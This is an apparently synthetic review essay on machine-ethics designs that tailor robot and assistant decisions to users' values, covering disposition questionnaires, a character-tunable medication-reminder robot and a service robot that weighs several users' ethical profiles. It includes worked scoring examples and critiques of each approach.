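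The test should catch some careless answers, but it could also reject principled ones. Clara, who thinks taking the fruit is wrong because it isn't hers, might rate her reasons for refusing 1, 1, 5 and 1. The designers' scores for refusing are 5, 2, 5 and 4. The smaller numbers in each pair add up to 8 and the larger ones to 16, so Clara scores 0.5 and the program discards her answer. The average ratings of the 76 people who refused the fruit in the pilot would score about 0.76 and pass, if their ratings for respect for the law stand in for social norms. The test is meant to capture individual ethics, but in this example it favors average ratings over those of someone with a single firm reason. The designers could lower the threshold, but the test would then catch fewer careless answers.

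Even when an answer passes, the system stores the designers' scores in the disposition instead of the user's ratings. For the woman who took a fruit and rated personal experience at 5, it records a 3. If her digital assistant later cited this record to explain a decision, it would be explaining her choice with the designers' reasons.

### What to do in a new situation

When an assistant faces exactly the same situation and options again, it can repeat the stored choice. For any other case, Donati and colleagues deliberately leave the rule to whoever builds or configures the system. Their suggestions include doing nothing, choosing at random, and following the disposition from the most similar situation.

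The designers' own figures show how delicate judgments of similarity can be. Suppose the assistant's only record is that its user would help the clerk when the ticket machine breaks down at the post office. The designers score helping at 5, 2, 4 and 1. The assistant must decide whether to swap her early slot at a public office with the man in the wheelchair, so it looks for the option most like helping the clerk.

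| Option | Others | Self | Norms | Experience | Similarity to helping the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 11/18 = 0.61 |
| Keep the slot | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 9/15 = 0.60 |

The assistant would swap, but only by a small margin. If the designers had scored keeping the slot 3 instead of 4 on consequences for oneself, its similarity would have been 9/14, or 0.64, and the assistant would have kept the slot. The assistant's choice would have changed even though the user's values were the same and she had never seen the score.

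Donati and colleagues also suggest comparing situations by counting the features on which they differ. This gives every feature the same importance, so whether the park is private matters as much as whether anybody is watching. Clara would presumably care much more about the park being private, while somebody afraid of getting caught would care more about being watched.

The researchers plan to use inductive logic programming to learn a rule for new situations from each person's stored dispositions. The method suits the task because logic programs can represent rules with exceptions, and *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* argues that most ethical rules have exceptions. The recipe experiment suggests that the method can work, but each user in that experiment had made 210 comparisons. The EXOSOUL questionnaire would yield at most thirteen examples per user, while the five features of the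 park alone can combine in 32 ways.

Nobody has tried this yet. The 2026 paper generated no data, and its examples use invented answers. It offers a precise way to record what a person would do and check it against her reasons, but it still lacks a step for dealing with one-off situations.

### Adjusting a robot's character

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, provide a complete decision procedure, at least for medication reminders. Three settings determine their robot's "character": how much it favours the resident's autonomy, how much it favours her well-being, and how much risk it will accept. The idea comes from virtue ethics, which judges people by their character and holds that they learn to act well by observing good examples.

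In one simulation, a resident postpones a robot's reminder to take her pill, then acknowledges it but does not take the pill. The robot can remind her again, record the missed dose in a log that a care worker reads several times a week, or alert a care worker immediately. A built-in rule requires an alert. The robot may break this rule only if the most similar cases in its memory, which an experienced care practitioner has judged, favour breaking it and the result fits the robot's character.

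The researchers compared four robot characters in six cases. In each case, a resident missed a painkiller, a blood-pressure pill or insulin, and had previously missed either no doses or two. When she missed a painkiller for the first time, a robot that favoured well-being reminded her again and eventually alerted a care worker. A robot that favoured autonomy and tolerated risk eventually just recorded the lapse. Another favoured autonomy but avoided risk. It kept reminding her for as long as she didn't take the pill, because merely recording the lapse was too risky, though this seems inconsistent with respecting her autonomy.

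When the resident missed insulin, or a blood-pressure pill after two earlier lapses, all four robots alerted a care worker as soon as they detected that she had not kept her word. The character settings made no difference in three of the six cases, because the practitioner's judgments agreed with the rule. This is reassuring for safety, but it also means the practitioner's views limit how far the robot can follow other people's views.

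Two ethicists rated each robot's behaviour in each case from 1 to 5. Their 48 ratings averaged 4.1, and only one was below 3. However, they were rating how acceptable the behaviour was given the robot's character, its rules and the practitioner's opinions, so a high rating does not mean that a resident would be happy with it. One ethicist thought the robots that strongly favoured autonomy should sometimes have overruled the practitioner. The resident was a program that postponed and acknowledged the reminders in the same way every time and never took the pill.

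Three settings need very little data, but they cannot express every reasonable preference. Ramanayake and Nallur admit that no combination of the settings would make the robot strict about a painkiller and lenient about blood-pressure pills, though a woman whose pain keeps her in bed might want that. Editing the stored cases instead is more precise but again requires many judgments.

The robot's explanations are better than those of most learned systems. The program fills in a prepared sentence with the rule it broke, the value the experts wanted to promote, and whether the risk was acceptable. It also logs which stored cases influenced the decision. Because these items determined the decision, the explanation cannot leave out a hidden influence, as a chatbot's can. A resident may still find "within accepted risk levels" a poor justification, but she or a care worker can find and change the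 case behind it.

### One robot with several users

A robot in a hospital or shopping centre has to serve people with different values. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) gives each user an ethical profile, which ranks from 1 to 5 how much precedence the user thinks people in various conditions should have. The ranks apply to everybody, so a user who gives urgency a high rank raises the priority of other people's urgent requests as well as her own.

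| Give precedence to | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| Disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| People in a hurry | 3 | 3 |
| People with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| People anxious in crowds | 3 | 1 |

In the paper's example, the robot is taking Alice and her small child to a bathroom, which they need urgently, when Bob, who is elderly, asks it to guide him to the pharmacy. Under Alice's ranks, her request scores 4 + 3 = 7 and Bob's scores 2. Under Bob's ranks, her request scores 5 + 3 = 8 and his scores 4. Alice's request scores higher under both profiles, so the robot stays with her.

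The robot reaches this result by simulating a negotiation between the users, introducing one condition at a time. It first presents Bob's age to Alice's side, where it scores 2 points, fewer than her 7. It might then present Alice's child to Bob's side, where this scores 5 points, more than his 4. In that case, the negotiation ends without any mention of her urgency. If the two sides cannot agree, the robot uses a default such as first come, first served.

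Reichert and colleagues tested the system with ten fictional users. Each user interrupted each of the others once, which made 90 cases. In all 90, the robot's decision matched the one the researchers had worked out by hand from the same profiles. In separate speed tests, decisions took about 1 to 1.6 seconds, most of which went to starting the software for the second user. These results are good evidence that the program does what its designers intended, and quickly enough to be useful. The researchers have not yet tested the system with real people, so the results don't show whether people would accept its decisions.

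Adding up ranks can also produce results a user would not expect. Alice ranks people in a hurry above both elderly people and disabled people. But somebody who is both elderly and disabled scores 2 + 2 = 4 by her ranks, which places them above somebody in a hurry, who scores 3. She may agree with that result, but she would not learn of it from a form that asks her to rank six groups.

The system needs little data, since each user supplies six numbers, and it can decide any request whose circumstances are on the list. Its decisions are harder to explain than the simple arithmetic suggests, because the robot must not reveal one user's conditions to another and deletes their data afterwards. If Bob asks why he has to wait, the robot cannot tell him about Alice's circumstances, so he cannot check that it applied his values correctly.

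### Who chooses the values and describes the situation?

These designs require little from the user because other people have already chosen which values count and described each situation in terms of those values. Critics can reasonably object that this is the harder part of the work.

The antibiotic case shows how much the outcome can depend on the description. The score of +2 for accepting the refusal assumes that the patient understands the consequences and is acting on her own convictions, not out of fear or confusion. Two experienced nurses might disagree about that after talking with her for an hour. Once they have settled it, applying the rule is easy. A robot would have to make the same judgment from her words and tone of voice, and neither the learned rule nor a value profile would help it do so.

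Reichert and colleagues acknowledge that designers choosing the values may build in their own ethics without noticing, and they recommend involving ethicists and groups of users. Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, worry that general principles are too vague to apply safely. They wonder whether a robot programmed to promote a patient's good would try to stop a surgeon from operating on her. They still want a care robot to have two principles, autonomy and vulnerability, but as guides to particular relationships of care rather than as laws from which it derives every action.

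This is a sensible way for a person to think about care, but it is less clear how it helps a programmer, because a guiding principle needs someone with judgment to apply it. Pirni and colleagues describe a fire that breaks out while a patient has guests at home, and ask whom her robot should save. They think the robot should consider everyone's interests, but accept that there is no single way to balance the owner's against the guests'. Even a perfect profile of the owner's values would not settle whom to save, because that decision is not hers alone.

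Leaving a value off the list causes subtler mistakes. If the list includes autonomy and health but not religion, a robot can record the religious patient's refusal only as a sign that she cares about autonomy. It would rightly respect her decision, but nothing would prompt it to look for another medicine that her faith allows. Interviews like those Misselhorn proposes would probably bring up religion. Letting users add their own values would be safer still, though somebody would have to teach the robot to recognise when those values were at stake.

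Pure learning still involves these choices and makes them harder to find afterwards. A user who discovers that her assistant scored the wheelchair swap at 4 for its effect on her can object to that score, but she could not do the same with a weight in a neural network.

Language models may take over some of the work of describing situations. In the tests on philosophers' dilemmas, leading models identified most of the considerations the philosophers listed. A robot could use such a model to identify the values at stake when the daughter rings at bath time, then apply the mother's weights to them. It could also tell the mother, "I treated this as a question of privacy", and she could correct this without understanding neural networks.

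But the explanation would be reliable only from that point on. The robot could show exactly how it weighed privacy against health, but not why the language model had listed privacy as relevant. Small changes in how somebody tells a story can alter a model's moral verdict, and they might also alter its list of relevant values. If the model omitted privacy, the weight the mother had given it would have no effect, and she might not discover the omission until her daughter had seen her in the bath.
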